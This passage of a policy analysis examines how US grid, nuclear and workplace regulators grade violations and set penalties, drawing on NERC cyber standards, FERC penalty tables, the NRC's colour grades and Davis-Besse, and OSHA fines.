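NERC's board ordered a review of the low-impact criteria in February 2021, after attackers compromised a widely used SolarWinds network management product. The review team concluded that low-impact systems are "truly low impact" individually, but that a coordinated attack on many of them could affect an entire interconnection, one of the continent's large synchronised grids. Most of the power plants concerned produce less than 500 MW.

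The following invented example has ten 400 MW plants, each with its own control system. The 1,500 MW threshold for a Medium rating is real. The criteria for a High rating apply to control centres, so the assumption here is that a control centre rates High if it can shut down 3,000 MW.

| Plants lost together | Capacity lost | Category of a single system that could do this |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 MW | Low |
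| 4 | 1,600 MW | Medium |
| 8 | 3,200 MW | High |

If each plant is out of service 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, four or more will be out together about two millionths of the time, and eight or more practically never, so it is reasonable to assess each plant separately. But an attacker who has found a way into one plant may be able to use the same method at the others, so losing eight may be almost as likely as losing one.

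Expected harm is also hard to divide among the plants. To keep the possible loss below 1,500 MW, owners have to secure seven of the ten, because four unsecured plants are enough to exceed that limit. Securing only one would not bring the loss below it. A regulator that assessed each plant separately would therefore wrongly conclude, for all ten, that protecting the plant was hardly worthwhile. If each plant has a different owner, no owner has much reason to go first.

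The cause-or-contribute test works better here than the impact categories do. A lapse at one of the eight plants contributes to the loss of 3,200 MW, even though it could never cause that loss alone. Elsewhere, "contribute" was a weak test because it could cover almost anything, but a wide test is easier to justify when an attacker deliberately combines small lapses.

The review team recommended three additional duties for low-impact systems with outside connections: checking the identity of remote users, protecting their login information in transit, and detecting malicious communications. It did not recommend moving any systems into a higher category. This was sensible, because moving every small system to Medium would have added many duties with little bearing on a coordinated attack, while the new duties concern the connections through which someone could reach many sites at once. In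 effect, NERC kept its ranking of systems and added the duties that matter most when low-impact systems fail together.

### The 2026 revision

In December 2024, NERC filed the three duties as CIP-003-11, a new version of its security management standard. FERC proposed to approve it in September 2025 and asked whether NERC should also study newer threats to low-impact systems. FERC (2026) approved it in Order No. 918, issued on 19 March and effective from 26 May.

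Two individuals, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, argued that the standard was incomplete. Haddad objected that it required owners to detect an intruder but not to respond. Ravnitzky wanted deadlines for responding and stronger barriers between systems, because an attacker might use a low-impact system to reach a more important one. FERC declined to add such conditions. It noted that owners of low-impact systems must already have incident response plans, and it encouraged NERC to address response times in future guidance.

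Their objection has some merit, because detection reduces harm only if someone acts before the attacker reaches enough plants, and a plan with no deadline does not ensure that. In the ten-plant example, the owner of the first plant has to respond, and probably warn the others, before the fourth is lost. FERC defended the new duties as a minimum that NERC could build on, and waiting for a fuller standard would have delayed that minimum.

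The standard costs little compared with a large blackout. FERC estimated that it would affect 1,673 organisations in the United States, each spending about $15,000 on paperwork over three years. It expected the 406 small ones to spend another $19,000 each on implementing the controls. If all 1,673 spent what the small ones do, the total would be about $57 million, although larger organisations will probably spend more. At $57 million, the standard would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a single $5 billion blackout by a little over one percentage point. Nobody can say whether it will, because such chances are usually estimated by counting past events.

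FERC also decided not to order another study, because NERC had published a broader review of its cyber standards, the CIP Roadmap, in January 2026. A NERC vice president, quoted by the American Public Power Association, said that a growing share of the technology that runs the grid, including low-impact systems, is not covered by the rules for medium- and high-impact systems.

Texas RE's *CIP Roadmap* (2026), a set of slides from the regional body for Texas, outlines the method behind the roadmap, which scores likelihood and impact separately. Likelihood includes how exposed a system is and how easily someone could compromise it, both of which a regulator can assess without waiting for attacks. Impact includes "Coordination or Aggregation Potential", so a small system can score higher if an attacker could combine it with others. One of the roadmap's near-term recommendations is to require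 more than a password for remote access to low-impact systems.

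## How grid regulators turn tiers into fines and audits

Enforcers at the regional bodies also judge likelihood and impact for each violation, but a fine still starts from the tier. The enforcer looks up the tier of the violated duty, scores the degree of the breach, finds the matching dollar range in a table, and sets a figure.

In a hypothetical example, Utility X had a High-tier duty to test 200 protective relays last year and tested 190. Utility Y had a Lower-tier duty to keep a log for auditors and kept none.

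### Scoring the breach

The Violation Severity Level separates X's ten missed tests from a failure to test any relay. NERC filed nearly 3,000 of these levels in March 2008, and FERC approved them, with some changes, in its *Order on Violation Severity Levels Proposed by the Electric Reliability Organization* (2008). NERC's drafters had sorted duties by type, such as having a procedure, carrying it out, or meeting a numerical requirement, and written criteria for each type. For some duties they divided the scale into quarters, so a company that missed up to 25% of the work scored Lower. On that scale X, which missed 5%, scores Lower, while Y scores Severe.

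FERC wrote four guidelines for judging severity levels, including one on consistency. For duties that a company can only pass or fail, NERC had rated failure as Lower in a telecommunications standard and High in a training standard. FERC saw no basis for the difference, because failing such a duty is always a complete failure. NERC seems to have let a duty's importance affect its severity level. This counts importance twice, because the tier already covers it.

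FERC preferred a graded scale wherever possible. For example, an operator who leaves one connecting line out of a power-flow calculation has done better than one who leaves out all of them. FERC's later single-lapse scoring for cyber duties was an exception. FERC also objected to vague grades. In one standard, an error in "one minor area" scored Lower and an error in "one significant area" scored Moderate, so two enforcers could easily score the same error differently.

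Another guideline requires the scale to match the rule. The tree-clearance standard required owners to write a yearly work plan and carry it out, but NERC's levels covered only elements missing from the plan, so no level applied to an owner who wrote a complete plan and never carried it out.

FERC also wanted each violation scored separately. NERC had proposed scoring reliability coordinators by how many times in a month they failed to direct companies to deal with a potential breach of an operating limit. Under such a scale, once a coordinator reached Severe, the highest level, further failures that month would not increase the penalty.

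The fourth guideline, that the levels should not lower current compliance, caused the most argument. From 2003 to 2006, an average of 95% of companies complied fully with the standards that NERC actively monitored. FERC worried that, with compliance this high, calling a 25% shortfall "Lower" would suggest that companies could let their work slip.

NERC and the Edison Electric Institute challenged this, and FERC replied in its *Order on Rehearing and Clarification and Accepting Compliance Filing* (2008). NERC said the old records covered about 200 companies under voluntary rules, whereas 1,800 were now registered. It also doubted those records because many companies had reported their own violations just before the rules became binding. It wanted to use only data from 2008. The Institute asked what past compliance had to do with the degree of a breach.

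FERC told NERC to use both sets of data, because levels with no baseline would be arbitrary. If most companies had fallen no more than 5% short of a requirement, NERC should start from that figure.

The Institute's question was a good one, and FERC only partly answered it. Past compliance shows what companies can manage, but not how much harm a missed test could do. Ten untested relays are as dangerous at X whether or not other utilities test all of theirs. FERC had kept the frequency of violations out of the tiers, but this guideline brought it into the severity scale. FERC's point is stronger as an argument about deterrence, since X gains from skipping ten tests if the fine is less than they cost. But in the High tier, even a Lower score can bring a fine far larger than the cost of ten tests.

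### The base penalty table

NERC's Sanction Guidelines, which govern these fines, include a table that gives a base penalty range for each combination of tier and severity level. The range applies to each violation for each day.

| Tier of the duty | Lower breach | Moderate breach | High breach | Severe breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | $1,000–$3,000 | $2,000–$7,500 | $3,000–$15,000 | $5,000–$25,000 |
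| Medium | $2,000–$30,000 | $4,000–$100,000 | $6,000–$200,000 | $10,000–$335,000 |
| High | $4,000–$125,000 | $8,000–$300,000 | $12,000–$625,000 | $20,000–$1,000,000 |

The largest figure matches the maximum Congress set in 2005, $1 million per violation per day. FERC adjusts that maximum for inflation and raised it to $1,584,648 in January 2025.

Y can be fined $5,000 to $25,000 for completely failing a Lower duty, while X can be fined $4,000 to $125,000 for slightly failing a High duty. Y has the higher minimum, but X's maximum is five times Y's, so the table doesn't determine which of them pays more.

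For a Severe breach, moving a duty from the Lower tier to the High tier multiplies the minimum fine by four and the maximum by forty. But X's maximum is 31 times its minimum, so the enforcer's choice within a range can matter as much as the tier. When FERC raised 59 tiers in 2007, it increased the maximum fines far more than the minimum fines.

The number of days a violation lasts can matter even more. Two cases under the same equipment-rating requirement, both handled by SERC, the regional body for the Southeast, show how far practice can depart from the arithmetic. Certrec's *Florida Power & Light Co. Noncompliant with FAC-008-5 R6*, a summary by a compliance vendor, reports a penalty of $120,000. In the other case, Certrec reports that the violation lasted 5,987 days, more than 16 years, because staff had mistaken an older circuit breaker for a newer model. Even at the smallest amount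 in the table, $1,000 a day, the penalty would come to almost $6 million. The guidelines let enforcers count days differently when they think it warranted, and they can hardly avoid doing so when a mistake goes unnoticed for years.

### Raising and lowering the figure

Enforcers then adjust the base amount. They can raise it if the company has broken the same rule before, its managers were involved, the violation lasted a long time, or the company concealed it. They can lower it if the company reported the violation itself, admitted it, agreed to settle, or had a good internal compliance programme. Cooperation can raise or lower a fine, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Considerations in Applying Credit in Penalty Assessments for an Entity's Cooperation* (2022).

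SERC gave Florida Power & Light credit for settling and found no relevant history. In the 16-year case, it treated repeated failures under the same requirement and its predecessor as a reason for a higher penalty, although one of the earlier failures had a different cause. Raising a penalty because of that failure is harder to justify than raising it for a repeated mistake, because fixing the earlier problem would not have prevented the later one.

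Suppose, with invented percentages, that enforcers add 50% for Y's history of violations and take 30% off for X because it reported itself. If they start from the bottom of each range, Y pays $7,500 and X pays $2,800. If they start from the middle, Y pays $22,500 and X pays $45,150. Which fine is larger depends on the starting point, which neither the tier nor the severity level determines.

A credit for self-reporting may not persuade a company to report. If auditors have a 50% chance of finding X's missed tests and the full fine is $64,500, staying silent costs X $32,250 on average, less than the $45,150 it would pay after reporting. If enforcers also add 50% for concealment, silence costs $48,375 on average and reporting becomes slightly cheaper. Together, the credit and the surcharge favor reporting only if enforcers can show that X hid the missed tests rather than overlooked them.

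### FERC asks how enforcers choose

By 2020 NERC had moved to enforcement based on the risk of each case, but it had not revised its Sanction Guidelines since 2012. In January 2020, FERC ordered an update as part of its five-yearly review of NERC (FERC 2020). It told NERC to explain how enforcers chose a base penalty within the range and how far each factor could raise or lower it. NERC also had to explain how they treated several violations by one company, the same violation by several subsidiaries of one parent, and a violator's ability to pay.

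During the review, the regional body for the Northeast also reported that it consistently used a "penalty calculator tool" provided by NERC. In 2007 NERC had said that it had no tools or formulas for working out penalties, and FERC had told it to submit any that it developed later. FERC now ordered NERC to submit any such tools for review. This was reasonable, since a formula that enforcers apply in every case can affect fines as much as the published table does.

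NERC filed its revision in September 2020, and nobody commented. NERC said the new text explained how enforcers choose the base amount, gave a potential range for each adjustment, and addressed FERC's other points. A legal commentary on LexBlog called the revised guidelines much shorter and clearer, and noted that the table was still the starting point. FERC accepted the revision in its January 2021 *Order on Compliance Filings* because the changes made the process more transparent. The order discusses the revision in two paragraphs and does not mention the calculator.

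Publishing the range for each adjustment lets a company see how far its fine could move, but it does not show whether two regional bodies would impose similar fines for the same violation. FERC could check this by giving both bodies the same case files and comparing the resulting fines.

### Judging the risk after a violation

The tier describes the harm that violating a duty could do in general. Once a company has broken the rule, the regional body's staff assess the harm this particular violation could have done and rate the risk as minimal, moderate or serious. According to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Enforcement Updates and Trends Webinar* (2022), this assessment helps set the base penalty and is based on the likelihood of harm and its potential magnitude. That likelihood is h, applied to one violation at one company.

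For X, staff would first establish which ten relays it had missed and for how long. They would then ask what could have happened if those relays had failed when the grid needed them. Next they would look for anything that made such harm less likely, such as backup relays that X had tested on time. Finally they would combine the potential harm and its likelihood, often using a matrix. In such a matrix, severe potential harm with a remote likelihood might produce a rating of minimal.

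Suppose the worst outcome is a $5 billion blackout. If tested backups cut its chance to one in a million, the expected harm is $5,000. Without backups, the chance might be one in a thousand, which makes the expected harm $5 million. Both cases have a High tier and a Lower severity level, so only the assessment of the individual case reflects the thousandfold difference.

As the tree-clearance penalties showed, this rating can be higher or lower than the tier. A complete failure of a High duty was rated moderate, and a breach of a Medium duty was rated serious.

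A tier fixed in advance avoids two problems with this judgement. Staff usually make it knowing that no blackout followed, which may lead them to set the likelihood too low. They also rely on the company for much of what they know about its backups.

### Where most violations end up

Whether the company pays a fine depends largely on the assessed risk. Enforcers can close a minimal-risk case as a "compliance exception", in which the company fixes the problem and NERC records it without a fine. They can close some moderate-risk cases similarly through a process called Find, Fix, Track and Report. Other cases go to FERC as notices of penalty.

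NERC posted 888 compliance exceptions and 173 Find, Fix, Track and Report cases between October 2022 and September 2023, according to McMillan's *NERC Annual Compliance Report Highlights*. Compliance exceptions made up about 84% of the cases enforcers closed by these two routes.

The *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (NERC, 2025) counts 4,884 compliance exceptions over about five years, or roughly 980 a year. Companies and regional bodies in the United States recorded 1,704 new violations in 2023 and 1,562 in 2024, so probably more than half of all violations are classed as minimal risk in the end. The share is uncertain because enforcers often close a case in a later year than it was reported, and they dismiss some cases. NERC says serious cases are a small percentage of the total.

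Five cyber security standards accounted for more than 800 violations in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). Outside cyber security, the most frequently violated standard was PRC-005, with 89 violations. It requires companies to maintain and test protection systems, the kind of duty that X neglected. A ranking by likelihood of violation would put the cyber standards far ahead, but the counts do not show how many of those violations were dangerous.

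Assessing every case takes time. NERC reports that minimal-risk cases took more than 16 months on average over the previous five years, and it calls the time spent on them disproportionate to their risk. Of the 1,704 violations recorded in 2023, enforcers processed only 165 as compliance exceptions within 180 days. But in 2024 they closed 1,812 cases, 250 more than arrived, and the backlog fell again in 2025.

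FERC and NERC check the lenient routes by sampling. For the 2022–23 cases, their staff examined 30 of the 888 compliance exceptions and 32 of the 173 others. A later review also found no problems, according to RTO Insider's *FERC, NERC Praise Low-Risk Violation Handling* (2025). A sample of 30 would probably reveal a common error but could easily miss a rare one. If 2% of the exceptions were actually serious cases, a sample of 30 would miss them all more than half the time.

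### Choosing what to audit

NERC also considers likelihood when deciding whether a danger to the grid calls for a rule at all. The method it described in 2020 sorts dangers into four groups by likelihood and impact. A danger with low likelihood and high impact can lead to a binding standard or a voluntary guideline, while one with low impact never leads to a standard, however likely it is. FERC accepted this method but warned NERC not to substitute guidelines for standards.

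Audit planning then starts with risks to the whole grid. Each year NERC and the regional bodies, together called the ERO Enterprise, choose which risks to prioritize. Their monitoring plan for 2026, the *2026 CMEP IP*, draws on NERC committee reports, analyses of grid events, and reliability assessments. The yearly plan identifies about sixty requirements that address the chosen risks, a small part of a rulebook that had 739 requirements in 2008.

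The regional body next does an inherent risk assessment of each company, based on what the company owns and operates and how much damage its failures could do. One row might look like this, with invented thresholds.

| Risk factor | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation the company controls | Under 500 MW | 500–1,500 MW | Over 1,500 MW |

A company with 2,000 MW would score High on this factor, and one with 100 MW would score Low. Auditors would have more reason to check relay testing at the larger company, because a faulty relay there could disconnect more of the supply. The audit plan can therefore allow for a company's size without changing the tiers, which the California cogeneration companies had wanted to reflect size. In the first quarter of 2025, regional bodies had completed these assessments for all 28 audits they had planned.

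The third step concerns internal controls, the checks a company uses to catch its own mistakes, such as software that warns X's managers about overdue relay tests. Good controls lower a company's v, so auditors can expect to find fewer violations per visit. NERC says reviewing controls helps enforcers judge how a company may perform in the future.

This is close to what the economics of inspection recommends, because the plan considers both the harm a company could do and its chance of breaking a rule. In practice, regional bodies reviewed internal controls in only 55% of their audits and spot checks in 2024. NERC's measure records only whether a review took place, so a company whose warning software has never worked counts the same as one whose software works well. NERC says it may later measure how effective the controls are.

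### What the tier still adds

If staff assess every violation separately, NERC could in principle drop the tiers and base each fine on the assessed risk. This would arguably be more accurate, because h varies greatly among companies with the same duty and staff know far more after a violation than a drafting team did years before. Many minimal-risk cases also end without a fine, so the tiers make no difference to the fine there, and the published sources for the audit priorities do not include the tiers.

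The main argument for keeping the tiers is that they make fines more predictable. A company deciding how much to spend on relay testing needs some idea of the fine for neglecting it. The table shows this only roughly, but a utility can see that the fine for the worst breach of a Lower duty starts at no more than $25,000 a day, while for a High duty it can start at $1 million. The tiers also limit enforcement staff, who could otherwise treat a missing log as a disaster because they disliked the company or had just seen a blackout. NERC has six regional bodies, and a common starting point probably keeps their fines closer together than six separate judgements would.

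These benefits are weaker than they look, because settlements can depart from the guidelines altogether. FERC accepted a similar compromise in its 2010 policy on the penalties it imposes itself. It published a weight for each factor to give companies more certainty, but kept the discretion to assess each case individually.

Keeping both the tier and the later assessment makes sense if the tier carries information about risk. NERC could test this by comparing the tier of each violated duty with the risk that staff later assigned. If violations of High duties were serious no more often than violations of Medium duties, the tiers would add little except different starting fines. The comparison would have to cover all violations, including those that end without a penalty, and account for staff knowing the tier when they assess the case. None of the eleven performance measures that NERC proposed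 in June 2025 makes this comparison.

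## Nuclear violations graded by the accident risk they add

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculate h, the likelihood of harm given a violation, whereas NERC and FERC mostly argued about it in words. For most lapses at a working reactor, the NRC does not set a tier in advance. When inspectors find one, staff estimate how much it raised the chance of an accident and grade it green, white, yellow or red. A breach of the same duty can be graded green at one plant and red at another.

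### From a broken pump to a colour

The accident in question is core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down. A plant's core damage frequency is the expected number of such accidents per year of running the reactor. These accidents are too rare to estimate the frequency by counting past ones, so analysts build up the estimate from parts in a probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, and multiply that frequency by the chance that all the safety systems meant to deal with the event fail.

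Since 2000, the NRC has used the Significance Determination Process to measure how far a lapse raised this frequency above the plant's normal level. The table gives the boundaries in the NRC's current manual, *Significance Determination Process* (2026), which took effect on 18 May.

| Colour | Significance | Added core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Added frequency of a large early release, per reactor-year |
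|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Up to 1 in 1 million | Up to 1 in 10 million |
| White | Low | Up to 1 in 100,000 | Up to 1 in 1 million |
| Yellow | Moderate | Up to 1 in 10,000 | Up to 1 in 100,000 |
| Red | High | Above 1 in 10,000 | Above 1 in 100,000 |

In a large early release, a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby have time to leave. The boundaries for such a release are ten times stricter, so the grade takes some account of how severe the consequences would be, as well as of h. The numbers are the same as in the NRC's 2011 edition, although Yellow then meant "substantial" significance and now means "moderate".

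In a hypothetical plant, a certain kind of power failure happens once in 50 years. Either of two backup pumps can then cool the core, and each fails 1% of the time. Core damage requires the power failure and both pump failures, so its frequency is 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 2 in a million per year. If a bad maintenance procedure leaves one pump unable to start, the frequency rises to 0.02 × 0.01, or 200 in a million per year, an increase of 198 in a million.

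That would be the increase if the pump stayed broken all year. Staff scale it by the exposure time, which is how long the pump could not do its job, including repair time. If the pump was out for 30 days, the lapse added 198 × 30/365, or about 16 in a million, which makes it Yellow.

| Time the pump was out | Added core damage frequency | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 in a million | Green |
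| 10 days | 5 in a million | White |
| 30 days | 16 in a million | Yellow |
| 200 days | 108 in a million | Red |

A longer lapse automatically gets a worse grade, so the NRC does not need a separate scale for duration, which is one part of the degree of breach. The NRC grades the operator's mistake, here the bad procedure. If a pump breaks and nobody was at fault, the NRC gives the failure no colour and deals with it in other ways.

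Under NRC (2000) guidance, the calculation covers every event that might have started an accident while the pump was out of service. An operator therefore gets no credit for a month in which the power happened to stay on. This approach guards against the hindsight that can affect grid enforcers.

The boundaries also put a number on "unacceptable risk", which NERC never did. A lapse that adds a one-in-5,000 chance of core damage is rated Red, even though it will almost certainly not cause any.

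### The corroded lid at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a nuclear plant in Ohio that was run by a subsidiary of FirstEnergy, the company whose failures led to the 2003 blackout. In early March 2002 the subsidiary told the NRC about a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. According to the NRC, workers had found it while repairing one of the tubes that pass through the lid. Leaking boric acid had eaten away the carbon steel, which is normally 165 mm thick at that spot, and left only 6.35 mm of stainless steel, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The company's analysis found that the corrosion had begun as early as 1996, according to a later NRC document.

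The stainless steel held and there was no accident, but the NRC graded the finding Red because the grade depends on what could have happened. *Largest fine ever sought against nuke plant*, a simplified rewrite of a news report, says the NRC put the chance of a meltdown at six in 1,000. If this second-hand figure refers to a single year, it is sixty times the Red boundary. Even at that risk, the plant would have avoided a meltdown 994 times out of 1,000.

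A Red finding brings follow-up inspections and requires the operator to produce an improvement plan. The NRC proposed a fine later, in April 2005. At $5.45 million, it was the agency's largest ever, according to the NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005). $5 million was for restarting the plant in May 2000 and running it without tracing and stopping the leak. The other $450,000 was for further violations, including giving the NRC incomplete and inaccurate information about how the company had cleaned and inspected the lid.

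ISHN's *NRC seeks $5.45 million fine* puts the cost of the two-year repair outage at $600 million, so the fine added less than 1% to the company's costs. The fine was also small compared with the risk. If a meltdown would cost $5 billion, like the invented disaster in the first section, a six in 1,000 chance of one has an expected cost of $30 million, and the formula would require a still higher fine because the company might never have been caught. The outage was a much stronger deterrent, but only because the corrosion had ruined an expensive part, and an operator whose neglect disables a cheap pump would not face a comparable repair cost.

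### Violations that a plant model cannot grade

A false report would not change the core damage frequency calculated by a plant model, because it does not stop a pump from working. The NRC uses a different scale, with four severity levels, for violations that are wilful, have actual consequences or impede its work. One episode can receive both a colour for the fault and a severity level for the lie about it.

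The levels below come from the draft enforcement policy attached to Crowell (2025), *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0009*, which records one commissioner's vote to approve the policy's latest revision.

| Severity level | Consequences that followed or could have followed | Example involving a system meant to prevent or limit a serious event |
|---|---|---|
| I | Serious | It fails when needed |
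| II | Significant | It could not have worked for an extended period |
| III | Moderate | It could not have worked for a relatively short period |
| IV | Slight, but more than minor | None given |

Violations at Levels I to III lead to a formal notice of violation and possibly a fine, while those at Level IV usually lead to neither, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' article *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). The NRC also treats notices for White, Yellow and Red findings as significant enforcement actions, so the two scales have roughly the same cutoff for significant enforcement.

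The severity of a violation involving false or missing information depends mainly on whether the NRC would have acted differently had it known the truth. The violation is typically Level III or worse if company officials impeded a specific decision and the truth would probably have changed it, and Level IV if the decision would probably have been the same. A wilful violation is also usually Level III or worse.

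Davis-Besse shows why the NRC can treat a false statement so seriously. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* reports that the subsidiary admitted the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to persuade the NRC that the plant was safe to run beyond the end of 2001. In an NRC press release, an agency official said the NRC "would have taken immediate action to shut down the plant" if it had known about the leakage. The false statements therefore helped to keep the plant running with a corroded lid.

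In the pump example, suppose a false test record hides a fault for 200 days that the operator would otherwise have fixed in 10. The extra 190 days move the fault from White to Red, but the colour does not reflect the lie's effect on enforcement. A lie that halves the chance of detection doubles the fine needed to deter the violation it hides. The NRC also has to doubt the operator's other records.

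Honest mistakes also count, because the NRC and the operators both rely on records to check that plants are safe. Under the draft policy, the severity level depends on what the operator should have reported. A late report can count for less than a missing one, and the NRC does not normally cite an operator for failing to report a fault it did not know about. This is more sensible than FERC's strict scoring of late documents under the cyber security rules. It also avoids the mistake of putting all reporting duties in the bottom tier just because most missed reports are harmless.

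The test's weakness is that it relies on NRC officials to say what they would have done, and after an embarrassing failure they have a reason to claim they would have acted. Their claim about Davis-Besse is plausible, since few regulators would knowingly let a reactor run with a leaking lid. But the agency had dropped an order to shut the plant for inspections, as the campaign group Nuclear Information and Resource Service complained in *Davis-Besse*. The false statements may not be the only reason the plant kept running.

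In January 2006, after the NRC's $450,000 penalty for dishonesty, the subsidiary agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution for lying to the government, as the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) reported. That is more than five times the NRC's fine for running the plant with the leak.

### How far to trust the number

The colour assigned to a violation depends on the accuracy of the risk model. If the second pump in the example fails 2% of the time instead of 1%, a ten-day lapse adds about 11 in a million to the accident risk and moves from White to Yellow. Regulators can hardly check the model's accident frequency for the whole plant against experience, because at one in 100,000 a year, a hundred reactors would have to run for a thousand years to produce one expected accident.

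The NRC responds that its decisions are "risk-informed" and not "risk-based", meaning that staff also consider evidence outside the model. When numbers are not enough, staff can grade a finding by criteria such as the remaining safety margin and the number of independent layers of protection left. This is reasonable when the model is uncertain, but it brings back some of the judgement that the calculation was supposed to replace.

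The method can also miss combinations of faults. Under the manual, staff compare each finding with the plant's normal risk, as if everything unrelated to that finding were in order. Suppose separate mistakes disable both pumps for the same ten days. Each mistake alone adds 5 in a million to the risk and is rated White. With both pumps out, nothing is left to cool the core after a power failure, so together the mistakes add about 550 in a million, which is far into Red. If a single mistake disabled both pumps, staff could assess the two faults together.

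While the reactor lid at Davis-Besse was corroding, the plant's emergency cooling also had defects, which the NRC graded separately. In its *Final Significance Determination for a White Finding and Notice of Violation* (2004), the NRC graded the faulty design of the high-pressure pumps White. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, had pointed out in 2003 that the plant would have needed its emergency cooling if the lid had given way.

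Grading can take a long time, partly because an operator can contest the grade at a public conference or in writing, and then appeal. At Davis-Besse it took almost 450 days from the first report of the cavity to the final Red grade on 29 May 2003. In a 2005 revision of its manual, the NRC attributed such delays to complex issues, missing tools, a lack of expertise and the seriousness of some findings. It now aims to finish within 255 days, which is still a long wait for a grade that determines how closely it watches the plant. To limit delays, senior staff plan difficult cases early, and they can decide on the best information available if the operator does not supply more in a reasonable time.

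Poor safety culture is harder to capture, because it can weaken many systems slightly without breaking any. Suppose careless management raises each pump's failure rate from 1% to 5%. The core damage frequency rises from 2 to 50 in a million per year, an increase large enough for a Yellow finding, but an inspector who tests both pumps will probably find that they work. A model can also include the chance that an operator makes a mistake in an emergency, but that chance is harder to measure than how often a pump fails a test.

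The NRC deals with safety culture mostly outside the colour grades. At Davis-Besse, the company submitted a consultant's review of its safety culture (NRC, 2003). The agency also looks for "cross-cutting" weaknesses that appear in several findings. In January 2026 the commissioners decided to record these weaknesses in broader categories and told staff to reconsider when a pattern should count (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). With broader categories, staff may notice a pattern more easily but have more trouble identifying its cause.

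### Changes to oversight in 2025 and 2026

A 2024 law directed the NRC to look for improvements in its inspections, and a 2025 executive order directed it to reduce "unnecessary burdens". In March 2026 the commissioners approved changes that, together with earlier and proposed ones, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

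The cut to engineering inspections is much deeper. These inspections took an average of 280 hours a year, and staff proposed a yearly inspection of 175 hours, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The commissioners accepted the 175 hours but scheduled the inspection every three years instead. That averages about 58 hours a year, almost 80% less than before.

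In Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026), NRC Chairman Ho Nieh defended the changes as a reflection of "high levels of industry safety performance". The NRC also dropped five inspection procedures that had found few problems and moved their most important checks into other procedures. But safety performance under the old schedule cannot show whether operators would perform as well with fewer inspections. According to Herrera (2026), *Staff Requirements*, the commissioners did ask for a review of the new engineering inspections after 24 months and said that staff could adjust the programme if safety declined significantly.

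Fewer inspections may also lengthen exposure times. If only an inspection would reveal a fault, and it is equally likely to start at any time, the fault lasts six months on average with yearly inspections and eighteen months with inspections every three years. In the pump example, six months is at the boundary between Yellow and Red. Operators' own tests should catch most faults much sooner, so this matters mainly for faults those tests miss, such as design errors.

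Since January 2026, a White fault that the operator finds itself no longer counts towards closer oversight, although inspectors still check that it has been dealt with. This gives operators a better reason to look for faults and report them. A second change that month stops several White findings from adding up to move a plant into a stricter category of oversight. The arithmetic supports this for small lapses at different times, but not for lapses that overlap, such as the two broken pumps. Two separate lapses that each add 2 in a million add only 4 in a million in total, which is still White.

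Under new screening rules, inspectors will document fewer Green findings, the lowest grade on the scale. The NRC says the change affects only the line between minor problems and Green ones. It saves effort on lapses that add almost no risk, but a decline in safety culture might first appear in these small lapses.

The enforcement policy changed less. The commissioners approved a revision in November 2025 that took effect on 27 February 2026 (NRC, 2026). It removes the verbal descriptions of the colours and revises several examples of severity levels. It also defines terms such as "repetitive" and "isolated", according to Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025). The maximum fine stays at $372,240 per violation per day, according to PRIA's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026). That is less than a quarter of the maximum for the grid.

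In September 2026 the NRC proposed a wider overhaul of its reactor rules (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The proposal, which is not final, would change how operators report defects, violations and non-emergency events, and reduce routine reporting and record-keeping. With inspectors spending fewer hours at each plant, the NRC will depend more on what operators tell it, so the remaining reports and the penalties for falsifying them will matter more.

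## Penalty tables for workplaces and hazardous waste

The NRC can calculate h, the likelihood of harm given a violation, because every reactor has a risk model. An inspector looking at an unguarded machine has to judge h on the spot. Two US agencies, one for workplaces and one for hazardous waste, each give their staff a table for turning such judgements into fines. The workplace agency uses "probability" to mean h, and the hazardous waste agency uses it to mean one part of h. Neither uses it to mean the chance that someone breaks the rule.

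### Grading a workplace hazard

Inspectors from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) grade the hazard they find rather than look up a tier assigned to the duty. They follow the steps in OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*.

The inspector first assesses how severe the resulting injury or illness could be. High severity means death, permanent disability or chronic, irreversible illness. Medium severity means a temporary condition that requires a hospital stay, and low severity means one that needs only minor treatment. If the potential harm is milder than that, the violation is "other-than-serious" and can carry no fine. The inspector does not consider probability when deciding whether a violation is serious.

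Severity and probability together determine the starting fine. The inspector rates the probability of injury as Greater or Lesser, considering how many workers are exposed, how often and how closely, and what training and protective equipment they have. In the manual's example, exposure for four hours a day, five days a week, may count as Greater. A task that someone does once or twice a year, with no known injuries, may count as Lesser.

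| Severity | Greater probability | Lesser probability |
|---|---|---|
| High | $16,550 | $11,823 |
| Medium | $14,187 | $9,457 |
| Low | $11,823 | $7,093 |

These amounts come from *2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update* (Gilmore, 2026). They are the same as in 2025 because a government shutdown prevented publication of the inflation figure the law requires for an increase. The highest fine in the table is also the legal maximum for a serious violation. Wilful and repeated violations can be fined up to $165,514 each. An employer that misses the deadline for fixing a hazard can owe $16,550 a day, generally for no more than 30 days, or $496,500 in total.

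OSHA's starting fine for the most severe serious hazards is only 2.3 times its starting fine for the mildest. That ratio has not changed since 2010, when the fines ranged from $3,000 to $7,000. The "high" severity rating also covers everything from a lost finger to several deaths.

OSHA's penalty system handles combinations of faults better than the NRC's colour grades do. If several violations together could make an injury more severe or more likely than any one of them would alone, inspectors can group them and grade the combined hazard. The drawback is that the group then counts as one violation with one starting fine.

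### The fine for an unguarded press

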